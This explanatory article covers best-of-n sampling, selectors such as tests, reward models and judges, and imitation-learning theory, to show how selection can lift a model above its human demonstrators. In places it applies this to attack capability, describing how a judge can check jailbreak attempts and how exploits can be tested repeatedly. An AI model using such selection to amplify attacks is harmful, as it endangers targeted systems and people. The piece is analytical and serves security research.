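# Best-of-n sampling and verifier filtering: how selection lifts imitated skill above the demonstrator

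## Copying people, making many attempts and choosing the best

Best-of-n sampling gets better work out of a language model without changing the model. Someone gives the model the same task n times and keeps the answer that scores highest under some method of choosing. A model trained to copy people should work at about their level, but if it makes many attempts and something reliably picks the best, the result can be better than what the typical person it copied would have produced. This matters for AI safety because, if it holds for essays and spreadsheets, it may also hold for fraudulent emails and code for breaking into computers.

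A model's demonstrators are the people or programs whose behaviour it copies. An imitator is a model trained only to predict or reproduce what its demonstrators did. An attempt is one complete output for a task, which could be anything from a sentence to two hours of programming.

### Where the variety comes from

Language models first learn to predict text. In pre-training, a developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same method to demonstrations, which are examples of people doing the task well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes both stages as standard practice. Developers choose the examples with care, but in both stages the model improves by matching the demonstrators' work, and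 the training doesn't measure whether that work was any good.

One example is WebGPT, a question-answering system from OpenAI. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-only web browser, then trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to issue the same commands to search, follow a link, quote a passage and write the answer.

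A model that imitates many people well also reproduces the differences between them. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that a language model copies a group of people with different abilities and biases, rather than any one person. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a pre-trained model to an author with a large cast of characters, because predicting the next post in a forum thread requires modelling the people who post there. A request for a piece of code therefore has a range of likely answers, from a beginner's to an expert's, and the wording of the request changes how likely each one is.

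Sampling turns this spread into text. The program running the model draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. One different token near the start can change everything after it, so two attempts at the same proof may use different methods. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary by dividing the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% becomes one of roughly 94% and 6%. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token and repeated attempts are essentially identical, which makes best-of-n pointless. Nakano's group used 0.8, a value they tuned with human ratings. Attempts that involve searching the web also vary because they may open different pages.

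### Choosing, and having something to choose

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$* (2026) gives the usual formal definition of best-of-N sampling, which is to draw N responses independently from one model for one prompt, score each, and return the highest-scoring one. The selector is whatever does the scoring, and there are four common kinds.

- A test runs the attempt and checks the outcome, much as someone with a ring of unlabelled keys tries each one in the door. Programmers use unit tests, short programs that check whether code returns the right results.
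- A reward model is a separate model that has learned from people's comparisons to give an attempt a score. A film service that predicts how much a subscriber will like something from their past choices works on a similar principle.
- A judge is a language model asked to grade or compare attempts, as when a job applicant pastes three cover letters into a chatbot and asks which is strongest.
- A person can also choose: a photographer goes through forty frames of a family to find the one where everybody's eyes are open.

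A reward model's scores have no natural unit. To train the model, annotators compare two answers to the same question and say which they prefer, and the developer fits the scores so that the gap between them predicts the choice. In the standard form that Liu and colleagues set out, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is the score. A gap of one point means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of two points about 88%. The scores only estimate human taste, so an attempt can score well because of errors in the estimate. Much open-ended work can't be checked by a test, but where a task allows one, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with rewards, recommends it because a program that checks results gives the same verdict every time and isn't affected by flattery.

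Coverage is the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds, whether or not anyone can tell which. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) compared coverage with the accuracy of selected answers. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, problems from the MATH benchmark. Coverage was 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem and 98.44% with 10,000. But when the researchers selected one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest improvement in accuracy between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

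The gap is sometimes narrower. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. One attempt fixed 67.0% of them. Eight attempts contained a correct fix for 79.0%, and a selector with no access to the final tests reached 76.4%, capturing 78.3% of the available gain.

Predicting the position a particular person takes on an issue is at the other extreme, because almost nothing marks out the right answer. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) reports on models attempting this task. One method prompted Gemini Flash for varied candidates, which included the person's actual stance 73.2% of the time. It picked that stance in only 34.8% of those cases, so it was right about a quarter of the time overall. Another method,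 which selected by agreement among attempts, picked correctly in 81% of the cases it covered, but it covered only 33.8% of cases, so its overall accuracy was nearly the same.

### The argument in four premises

The case that selection lifts an imitator above the people it copied can be set out like this:

1. An imitator's attempts vary in quality, and the best of them exceed what the typical demonstrator produces.
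2. A selector can recognise those better attempts.
3. The selector's errors do not eat up the gain.
4. Failed attempts cost little.

Conclusion: an imitator plus a selector yields work above the level of the typical demonstrator.

A perfect imitator's attempts would vary in quality just as the demonstrators' own work does, so half would beat the median demonstrator's, and ten attempts would almost always include one that did. Real imitators can fall well short of this. On a set of competitive programming problems, Brown and colleagues raised the coverage of one small model, Gemma-2B, from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters, solved none of the problems in 10,000 attempts at each, so a selector would have had no correct solution to choose. They may have failed because their training data contained less code.

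A selector can plausibly recognise the better attempt because judging is often easier than doing. Liu and colleagues note that annotators find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The selector also doesn't have to be reliable on each comparison. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that if a comparison favours the better attempt with probability even slightly above one half, repeating it and taking the majority result reduces the error exponentially. By their formula, a comparison that is right 55% of the time gives the wrong majority less than 1% of the time after 1,000 repeats. The proof assumes that the repeats err independently, so it doesn't cover a judge with a fixed blind spot, who will make the same mistake each time. The selector also needs some information about which attempts are better. In another of their constructions, nearly every attempt is good, but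 nothing the selector can see depends on which ones are bad, so further attempts don't help it.

A larger n can backfire when the selector makes errors. A false pass is a bad attempt that the selector accepts, and every extra draw is another chance to produce one. If the selector gives some bad attempts very high scores, a large enough sample will contain one of them, and the selector will choose it. Over-selection is the point at which a larger n makes the chosen attempt worse for this reason. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes a similar decline in voting, where more attempts make a wrong answer more certain to win if it is the model's most common answer. The paper adds that sound checkers exist in a few domains, such as code with a test suite or a proof in a proof-checking language, but are missing from most.

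The cost of making many attempts is partly the cost of computing. In 2024, Brown and colleagues compared the price of fixing software faults with different models. Five attempts by a cheap model, costing under four cents in total, fixed 29.62% of the faults, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, costing 17 cents, fixed 26.70%. Failed attempts can also do harm outside the computer running the model. A program that fails on the developer's machine wastes only a few cents, but a fraudulent email that fails to fool its recipient may alert the recipient's whole company.

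WebGPT relied on all four premises. Besides the demonstrations, Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, trained a reward model on most of them, and had their largest imitator answer each question 64 times. People preferred the answer the reward model scored highest to a demonstrator's answer 56% of the time, counting ties as half, and to a single answer from the same imitator 68% of the time. The researchers took the 56% figure as a sign that human feedback was essential, because they did not expect imitation alone to pass 50%, although they allowed that an imitator less noisy than its demonstrators might. The six-point lead is modest, and it measures only annotators' preferences. The system still fell short of human performance on a separate set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions.

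Selection would let a model trained on human text exceed the attack skill of the people who wrote it, without new training or knowledge. This matters for security because people have often treated the human level as a natural limit on such models. If attack skill did stop at about that level, defenders would have a rough idea of what to prepare for. Selection requires only repeated attempts and a way to tell success from failure, and attackers sometimes have a very good test. They can run an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and see whether it opens the system. A judge can read the reply to a jailbreak, a prompt meant to draw out an answer that a model's developer trained it to refuse, and decide whether it worked. There is no comparable way to test a phishing message, which is meant to trick someone into giving up a password or money, without sending it.

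The assumption that copying stops at the human level is disputed. In *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, a writer can easily produce a list of large numbers followed by their prime factors by multiplying the primes first, but predicting the factors from the numbers is very hard. Commenters on the essay agreed that the training task has no ceiling at human level, but objected that its difficulty in principle is weak evidence of what a model with limited resources will learn.

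### Better than whom?

"Above human level" can mean better than the typical demonstrator, better than the best demonstrator, or better than all the demonstrators working together. The typical demonstrator is the middling member of the group, and the best is the one with the highest average over all the tasks in question. The third standard is the best the group could do if its members pooled their knowledge and gave each task to whoever handled it best. The conclusion is much easier to defend for the typical demonstrator than for the other two standards.

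Suppose three security testers each examine the same thirty programs: ten websites, ten phone apps and ten routers. The website specialist finds the flaw in eight websites, two phone apps and two routers, for a total of twelve. The phone specialist also finds twelve, eight of them in phone apps. The router specialist finds fifteen, with nine in routers and three in each of the other groups. The typical tester finds twelve flaws and the best finds fifteen, but giving each program to the right specialist would find twenty-five, and collaboration might find more. An imitator that finds sixteen has beaten every individual tester but still finds far fewer than they could as a team.

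Researchers usually take the best demonstrator as their standard. *Transcendence* (2024) uses its title word for a model that scores higher on average across the test tasks than every expert it learned from, and Abreu and colleagues use the same definition. The four premises support a weaker claim, since they mention only the typical demonstrator. To beat the best one, the imitator has to produce attempts at that person's level or above often enough for a selector to find them, or else draw on different people's strengths for different tasks. To beat the whole group, it would need attempts that none of them would have made even with the others' help, and a faithful copy has no obvious source for those.

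Few models in use today are faithful copies in this sense. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* lists synthetic data from other models among the training material, alongside text from the internet, and describes further training after that. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and is changed so that the kind that earns rewards becomes more likely. For mathematics and code, the reward often comes from a test. Steven Byrnes, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, argues that imitation still supplies most of what these models can do, even though reinforcement learning makes a large practical difference. In an example with invented numbers, imitation raises a model's chance of completing a task from practically zero to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. One reader replied that a small amount of information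 can have a disproportionate effect if it changes how a model reasons. It is also unsettled how much reinforcement learning adds ability and how much it makes existing successes more frequent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) examines this question by comparing models over large numbers of attempts. Either way, a current model's single attempt already reflects a good deal of reinforcement learning, so even when it beats the typical person, copying may not be the reason.

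## Whether copying alone can beat the people copied

Measuring how much a selector adds requires knowing how well an imitator does without one. An imitator is usually expected to do about as well as whoever it copied. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that people are often confused about how an imitator could outperform its expert, and answers that imitators generally aren't designed to. A short proof shows that they can't in one simple setting, but exceptions can occur where the proof's assumptions don't hold.

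### The averaging theorem

The proof comes from *Transcendence*, by Edwin Zhang and colleagues. They imagine a group of demonstrators who all face the same mix of tasks. Each time a task comes up, a randomly chosen demonstrator adds an answer to the training data. Every answer has a reward, a number for how good it is. The imitator has unlimited data and can learn any pattern, so it copies the data's probabilities exactly. It then generates answers by sampling at temperature 1.

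1. On any task, the imitator's probability of giving a certain answer is the average of the demonstrators' probabilities. If three chess players would make a move 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the imitator makes it 50% of the time.
2. The expected reward on a task is the sum of each answer's reward multiplied by its probability. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the expected rewards.
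3. This is true of every task, so it is also true of the average over all tasks. The imitator's overall reward is the mean of the demonstrators' overall rewards.
4. A mean is never larger than the largest number that goes into it, so the imitator never beats the best demonstrator.

With k demonstrators, R(imitator) = (R₁ + … + R_k)/k ≤ max(R₁, …, R_k). The three security testers described earlier found 12, 12 and 15 flaws in the same 30 programs. A perfect imitator of all three would find 13 on average, slightly more than the typical tester but fewer than the best.

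### Low temperature as a vote

The theorem no longer applies once the temperature drops below 1. Suppose five players face the same chess position, and each finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular blunder. If each player's blunder is different, the imitator gives the good move a probability of 40% and each blunder 12%. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely move even more likely, so the imitator plays the good move more often. But if four of the players make the same blunder, that blunder has a probability of 48%, and lowering the temperature eventually makes the imitator choose it every time.

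| Temperature | Chance of the good move, five different blunders | Chance of the good move, four players share a blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 29% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature zero, the imitator in effect gives the answer its demonstrators give most often. *Transcendence* calls this a majority vote, although the answer only needs to be more common than any other. The paper proves that if always taking the most likely answer beats the best demonstrator, then so does sampling at any low enough temperature. This works, for example, with a single demonstrator who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random, or with a group of specialists who guess outside their own fields. Suppose there are three specialists in different fields, and each question has ten possible answers. The specialist who knows the right answer contributes a third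 of the total probability to it, and random guesses by the other two bring it to 40%, while each wrong answer gets under 7%. If the questions are spread evenly over the three fields, each specialist scores 40% overall, and the imitator at temperature zero scores 100%.

Lowering the temperature uses only the model's own probabilities, and no selector checks whether a finished attempt is good.

### The chess experiment

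The researchers tested the idea on chess because players' ratings measure skill well. They took about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023 and discarded those by players rated above a cap. They then trained small models, of about 50 million parameters, to predict the written record of each game one character at a time. The models were given the moves and results, but not the players' ratings, a picture of the board, or the rules. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three difficulty levels.

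At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, while the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. The models had up to five tries at producing a legal move before they forfeited the game. This is a very weak form of selection, and it can hardly explain the result, because five tries at such a low temperature are nearly identical.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Over 100 games by the model capped at 1000, Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning averaged 37.8% for moves sampled at temperature 1 and 39.95% for moves sampled at 0.001. In some positions the gain was over five percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonably and lose through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player.

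The paper attributes the failure at 1500 to a lack of variety in the data. It suggests that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Players' choices in common positions did vary less as the cap rose, but this comparison covers only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. Another possible explanation is that models this small can't learn to play much better than 1500, since the models trained with caps of 1000 and 1300 both ended up near that rating.

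A simpler simulation supports the explanation based on variety. Five artificial labellers sorted data into ten categories, each using a slightly wrong version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best of them when the labellers differed a lot and the temperature was low. The paper makes only modest claims about what this means for more advanced AI. It describes the effect as removing errors and offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

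### When people write about what they know

The theorem also assumes that every demonstrator answers the same mix of tasks. But lawyers write more about law than about plumbing, and this difference alone can make an imitator better than every one of its demonstrators, even at temperature 1. Suppose each of the three security testers writes 80% of the reports on their own specialty and the other two write 10% each. An imitator asked about a website will then usually answer as the website specialist would. On average it finds 6.9 flaws in the ten websites, 6.9 in the phone apps and 7.6 in the routers, for a total of 21.4, compared with fifteen for the best tester.

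Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, although nobody compares attempts to pick the best. Instead, the imitator's answer to a question reflects the people who usually answer it. For two demonstrators, Abreu and colleagues prove that an imitator at temperature 1 can beat both only if whoever is better at a task also tends to write about it more. If both write equally about everything, this condition fails and the averaging theorem applies again.

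Their taxonomy lists three ways a model can outperform the best demonstrator: skill selection, skill denoising (the voting effect) and skill generalization, which combines what different people know to answer a question none of them could answer alone. To test these, the researchers built a large network of facts about invented people and places, so that a model couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. Simulated experts, each with a different set of true and false beliefs, then wrote paragraphs about these facts.

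For denoising, each expert got as few as 20% of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest. The small model GPT-2 learned from 100 of these experts and answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, it stayed close to the experts' level, as the theorem predicts. For skill selection, the experts knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model became almost perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

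Generalization was harder because it required combining facts from different experts. For example, one expert might know who designed a bridge and another might know where that designer was born, while the test question is where the bridge's designer was born. A larger, billion-parameter model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the training paragraphs in different ways raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, its score passed 60%, because at least one expert had known each step. The taxonomy doesn't cover the discovery of skills that nobody in the data has.

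All of this depends on people writing mainly about subjects they understand. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives conspiracy theories and astrology as cases where the most talkative people may be the least accurate. An imitator will answer a question about star signs as an astrologer would.

### Five mechanisms and four meanings of "superhuman"

Cunningham lists five ways an imitator could do better than people. Two of these, noise and specialization, correspond closely to denoising and skill selection, and a third, interpolation, resembles generalization. In a simple version of his interpolation example, two people know that a set lunch costs $15. One also knows that it costs $11 without the drink, and the other that it costs $12 without the dessert. Neither knows the price without the drink and the dessert, but a model that learns from both people can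 work out that it is $8, as long as the discounts add up.

Cunningham's fourth mechanism is a better prior, or starting assumption, about what patterns to expect. A model that learned from old astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. The wording of the prompt might then matter. The model might answer as an astronomer of the time would have if asked where Venus will be in June, but predict what was actually seen if given the opening words of an observation record. Cunningham had no clear real example of this.

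The fifth is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to explain it. Many people can recognise a persuasive speech but couldn't write one. A model that has learned their judgements can search for text they would rate highly. That search amounts to selection by a reward model, so it goes beyond copying.

How far each mechanism can take an imitator depends on what counts as superhuman. Cunningham defines four levels by the size of the errors. Suppose three people guess the weights of two crates that each weigh 100 kg. Anna guesses 90 and 110, Ben 100 and 80, and Carla 125 and 95. The table shows the largest average squared error a computer could make and still qualify at each level.

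| Level | The computer must do at least as well as | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | people do on average | 208 |
| Medium | the average of everybody's guesses | 25 |
| Strong | the best single person (Anna) | 100 |
| Super-strong | the best guess on each question | 12.5 |

In this example, the medium level is harder to reach than the strong one because some guesses are too high and others too low, so their average is very accurate. With other numbers, the order can reverse. An imitator that gives the average guess reaches the first three levels in this example without any knowledge of crates. Chess moves and sentences can't be averaged as weights can, so a vote has to replace the average.

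Cunningham thinks that models can easily reach the first three levels by reducing noise and combining specialists' knowledge, but that the super-strong level requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. In 2023 he found the evidence for superhuman performance unclear, partly because many benchmarks used human answers as the correct ones and so could not show a model surpassing humans.

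### Predicting text and writing it

The averaging theorem seems to conflict with Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that predicting text can take more intelligence than writing it. In *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, he compares a language model to an actress playing someone who makes mistakes. She has to work out which mistakes that person would make, so she may be much cleverer than her character. He adds that people may spend hours on a text, whereas the model has to predict each word with a small, fixed amount of computation. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* uses the same point to reject the idea that a model can't be smarter than the smartest writers it learns from.

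A model can understand a game better than the people it copies and still play no better than they do, just as an actress makes her character's mistakes on stage even when she knows better. A model that predicted 1000-rated chess players perfectly would play like them at temperature 1, however well it understood chess, because the theorem limits only what the model produces.

Yudkowsky's prime-factor example is different because the writer knew the factors before writing down the numbers. A perfect imitator would do no better than that writer, as the theorem requires, but it would be factoring numbers that no person could factor from the number alone. In the theorem, therefore, a demonstrator is a person together with everything they knew or had looked up when they wrote.

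The replies to the essay were mostly about what real models learn. In the comments, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared the training task to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the other's move in advance. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard, but a player can win a third of the time by guessing. He also asked whether a model's most useful reasoning is done to predict people or copied from the steps they write down. If a model forecasts the news better by imitating a person's reasoning than by predicting the outcome directly, much of its skill is probably copied.

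Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, argued that the easiest way to predict someone's systematic errors is often to go through the same faulty reasoning, and that random errors are close to unpredictable. He also argued that human brains predict sensory input, a task that has no upper limit either, so the difficulty of prediction doesn't distinguish models from people. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* later made the same comparison. Yudkowsky replied that he had only been rebutting the claim that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the people who wrote it. Kulveit agreed that this claim is wrong, but still thought the essay's reasoning was faulty.

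A commenter called titotal argued that a model trained only on human games would learn to play human chess and would lose badly to Stockfish, an engine built to win. Tom Shlomi replied that if the training records name the winner before listing the moves, telling the model in the prompt that White wins could produce stronger play for White. The results in *Transcendence* are somewhere between these positions. The model capped at 1000 gained several hundred rating points, but Stockfish's evaluations still gave it a less than even chance against the lowest Stockfish level tested.

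The exchange produced little evidence about how far above human level a pure predictor would get. A later reviewer of the essay thought the question had little practical importance by 2024, because developers were already using synthetic data and human feedback.

### What a vote throws away

Voting removes rare good ideas along with scattered errors. Suppose that in a chess position 5% of players would see a winning sacrifice and the other 95% would all make the same safe move. The imitator always makes the safe move at temperature zero. The specialist who knew the right answer could win a vote because everyone else's guesses were scattered, but here the other players all choose the same move.

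A selector can pick out the sacrifice even though the imitator plays it only once in twenty draws at temperature 1. If a program draws fifty moves at that temperature, the sacrifice will appear at least once about 92% of the time, and a strong chess engine can recognise it as the best of the fifty. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes play steadier, but the sacrifice then appears only about once in 360 draws. A setting that improves the average attempt can therefore leave the selector with no exceptional move to choose.

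## What the best of n attempts is worth

The 92% chance that fifty draws will include the winning sacrifice comes from a short formula. The single-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds, so an attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, then all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Coverage is the chance that this doesn't happen:

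coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the sacrifice, p is 5%, so the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A perfect selector always picks the best attempt, so it succeeds whenever any attempt does. Real selectors make mistakes, so their success rates are lower than these figures.

### How many attempts a success takes

Setting (1 − p)^n to one half gives the number of attempts needed for even odds of success, n = log 2 / −log(1 − p), where log is the natural logarithm. When p is small, −log(1 − p) is almost equal to p, and log 2 is about 0.69, so even odds take about 0.69/p attempts. An imitator that succeeds 1% of the time needs 69 attempts, and one that succeeds 0.1% of the time needs 693. A 95% chance of success takes about 3/p attempts, or 299 for the first imitator and 2,995 for the second.

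With a pass-or-fail test, the program can stop at the first success instead of fixing n in advance. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call this rewind-and-repeat. It takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 100 when p is 1%. This average is higher than the 69 attempts needed for an even chance of at least one success, because a few very long runs of failures pull it up.

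By the same formula, if p is 0.03%, then 10,000 attempts will all fail about 5% of the time. The Pythia models' 10,000 failures at each programming problem therefore show only that p on any one problem was probably below 0.03%, not that the problem was beyond them.

Putting an observed success rate into the formula underestimates coverage on average, because coverage rises more slowly as p grows. Suppose one attempt out of ten succeeds. The formula gives 41% for the coverage of five attempts, but exactly half of the possible groups of five drawn from the ten contain the successful attempt, which gives 50%. Counting groups gives the right answer on average, and Brown and colleagues used this method for all their coverage figures.

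### Better than a fresh attempt

Many tasks have better and worse answers instead of a pass mark. For these, one simple measure of what selection adds is how often the best of n attempts would beat one more attempt from the same imitator. If we rank all n + 1 attempts, each is equally likely to come top. The extra attempt therefore comes top with probability 1/(n + 1), and the best of the other n beats it with probability n/(n + 1). That is 80% for four attempts, 91% for ten and 99% for 99. Because the result uses only the ranking, it doesn't depend on how quality is distributed or require a unit for measuring it.

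Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n's win rate against a single fresh attempt is at most n/(n + 1), and that ties lower this limit. If an imitator has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and gives each half the time, best-of-n soon gives the right answer almost every time as n grows. But half of the fresh attempts are right too, so if a tie counts as half a win, the win rate can't exceed 75% however large n becomes.

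WebGPT's best of 64 answers beat a single answer from the same imitator 68% of the time. A selector that always picked the answer the annotators liked most would have won 64/65 of the time, or about 98%, apart from ties. Most of the possible gain from selection was therefore lost, either to the reward model's errors or to ties and disagreements among the annotators.

The ranking argument also extends to the people the imitator copied. If a perfect imitator makes n attempts at a task and m randomly chosen demonstrators make one each, all n + m pieces of work come from the same distribution, so the best is one of the imitator's with probability n/(n + m). The best of ten attempts beats one random demonstrator's work 91% of the time, but it beats the best work from a group of 100 demonstrators only 9% of the time. The imitator needs 100 attempts to have an even chance against that group.

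### How much better the best attempt is

A win rate doesn't measure how much better the best attempt is, which depends on how quality varies. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), so that about two thirds of attempts fall within one standard deviation of the mean. The best of 10 attempts is then on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51, the best of 1,000 is 3.24, and the best of 10,000 is 3.85. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before.

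The best of n attempts should be near the level that only one attempt in n exceeds. On a bell curve, the share of attempts more than t standard deviations above the mean falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Setting this share equal to 1/n gives t = √(2 log n) as a rough estimate of how far the best attempt lies above the mean. For 10,000 attempts the estimate is 4.29, somewhat above the true 3.85, because the rough expression for the tail leaves out a factor that makes high values rarer still. The relative error shrinks as n grows. In a simplified model of selectors that make mistakes, Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, find that the benefit of marking down unusual answers grows at least at this same √(log n) rate.

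These are standard deviations of the imitator's own attempts at one task, so if those attempts barely differ, even 3.85 standard deviations may be a trivial improvement. If the imitator's typical attempt is one standard deviation below the typical demonstrator's, the best of about four attempts will match the demonstrator's on average. If it is two below, the imitator needs nearly 30 attempts, and if it is three below, about 450.

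Other distributions behave very differently. The table compares the expected best attempt for three invented cases. In the first, essay marks follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. In the second, every mark from 0 to 100 is equally likely. In the third, each attempt is a business idea worth at least $1,000, and the chance that it is worth more than x thousand dollars is 1/x². This third distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely good attempts are rare, but much more common than on a bell curve.

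| Attempts | Bell curve (marks) | Limited range (marks) | Heavy tail ($ thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 2 |
| 10 | 75 | 91 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 85 | 99 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 92 | 99.9 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 99.99 | 177 |

When quality has a maximum, the best attempt approaches it and further attempts add almost nothing. The bell curve therefore fails on any scale with a top mark once there are enough attempts. For the best of 100,000 essays, it would predict a mark of 104 out of 100. With the heavy tail, every hundredfold increase in attempts makes the best idea about ten times as valuable. Which case applies depends on the task. A chess position has a best legal move that more attempts can't improve on, whereas the value of an invention has no obvious limit.

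### No output becomes more than n times as likely

Selection can return only what the imitator produces. This hardly matters with unlimited attempts, because a model that gives every possible text some chance would eventually solve every problem, as Brown and colleagues note in *Large Language Monkeys*. With a fixed number of attempts, there is a firm limit on what selection can achieve, and the proof is short.

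1. Suppose the imitator produces a certain output with probability q on each attempt.
2. Best-of-n can return that output only if it appears among the n attempts.
3. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The output therefore appears with probability at most nq.
4. So best-of-n returns it with probability at most nq, which is n times its original probability.

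The proof holds however the selector chooses, so the limit is the same for a perfect selector, a careless one, or one built to find harmful outputs. If the imitator writes a working attack once in a million attempts, best-of-1,000 will return one at most once in a thousand uses. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that finding a rare behaviour depends on how likely the original model was to produce it and how many draws are made.

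Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given output when no two outputs have the same score. It is F^n − G^n, where F is the chance that an attempt scores no higher than that output and G is the chance that it scores strictly lower. This is the chance that all n attempts score at or below the output, minus the chance that they all score below it. For the highest-scoring output, it becomes 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is the coverage formula again.

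Selection raises the probability of lower-ranked outputs by less, or reduces it. If an individually unlikely output scores higher than a fraction u of all attempts, selection multiplies its probability by about n × u^(n−1). With ten attempts, the best output becomes nearly ten times as likely, one that outscores 90% of attempts becomes about four times as likely, and one in the middle of the ranking becomes about one-fiftieth as likely. Outputs that outscore less than about 77% of attempts become less likely.

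Researchers often sum up all these changes in one number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between best-of-n and the imitator. For each output that best-of-n returns, it compares the probability of getting that output with selection to the probability of getting it without. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio. It is zero if selection changes nothing. Because the ratio is never more than n, the divergence is never more than log n, and a closer look gives a slightly lower limit:

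divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

To see where this comes from, suppose each output is so unlikely that the attempts never repeat. The chosen attempt's rank, u, is then the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average of log u is −1/n. The logarithm of the ratio n × u^(n−1) is log n + (n − 1) log u, so its average is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The limit is 1.40 for ten attempts, 3.62 for 100 and 8.21 for 10,000. These are logarithms, and undoing them gives odds. Suppose someone thinks a text is equally likely to be an imitator's single attempt or the best of ten, and then compares how probable the text is under each. If it is the best of ten, the odds will typically move to about four to one in favour of that. For the best of 10,000, they will move to several thousand to one.

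Beirami and colleagues showed that the expression, which earlier papers often treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound, and that the true value can be far smaller. With two equally likely outputs, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The expression is nearly exact for long, varied answers, where the same text is unlikely to come up twice. In the researchers' tests of Google's Gemma 9B model, it was already too high at about 20 attempts for prompts with few plausible answers, such as "What is the capital of France?"

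A small divergence matters to developers because it suggests that the model has kept its other abilities. Best-of-n keeps the divergence small, but it can need more attempts than other methods. To win 90% of comparisons with a fresh attempt, best-of-n needs nine attempts and has a divergence of about 1.3. Rewind-and-repeat can reach the same win rate in five attempts on average by accepting the first one that falls in the top fifth, but its divergence is about 1.6.

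### Why progress slows on a set of tasks

According to the coverage formula, each further attempt at a single task should cut the remaining chance of failure by the same fraction, so that chance should fall exponentially. At p = 1%, it halves every 69 attempts. Coverage on a whole benchmark rises far more slowly.

Brown and colleagues measured this on five sets of tasks in mathematics and programming. On SWE-bench Lite, another set of real software faults, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. If every fault had had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed, though, 30 attempts would have fixed more than 99% of them. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt at each and 57% with 10,000. If every problem had had the same chance of being solved,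 2,000 attempts would have solved more than 99% of them.

The reason is that some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose the success rates of a set of tasks follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The curve Beta(1, 99) has an average of 1%, but half of its tasks have a p below 0.7% and a tenth have a p below about 0.1%. Its density is 99(1 − p)^98. The share of tasks still unsolved after n attempts is the average of (1 − p)^n over this curve:

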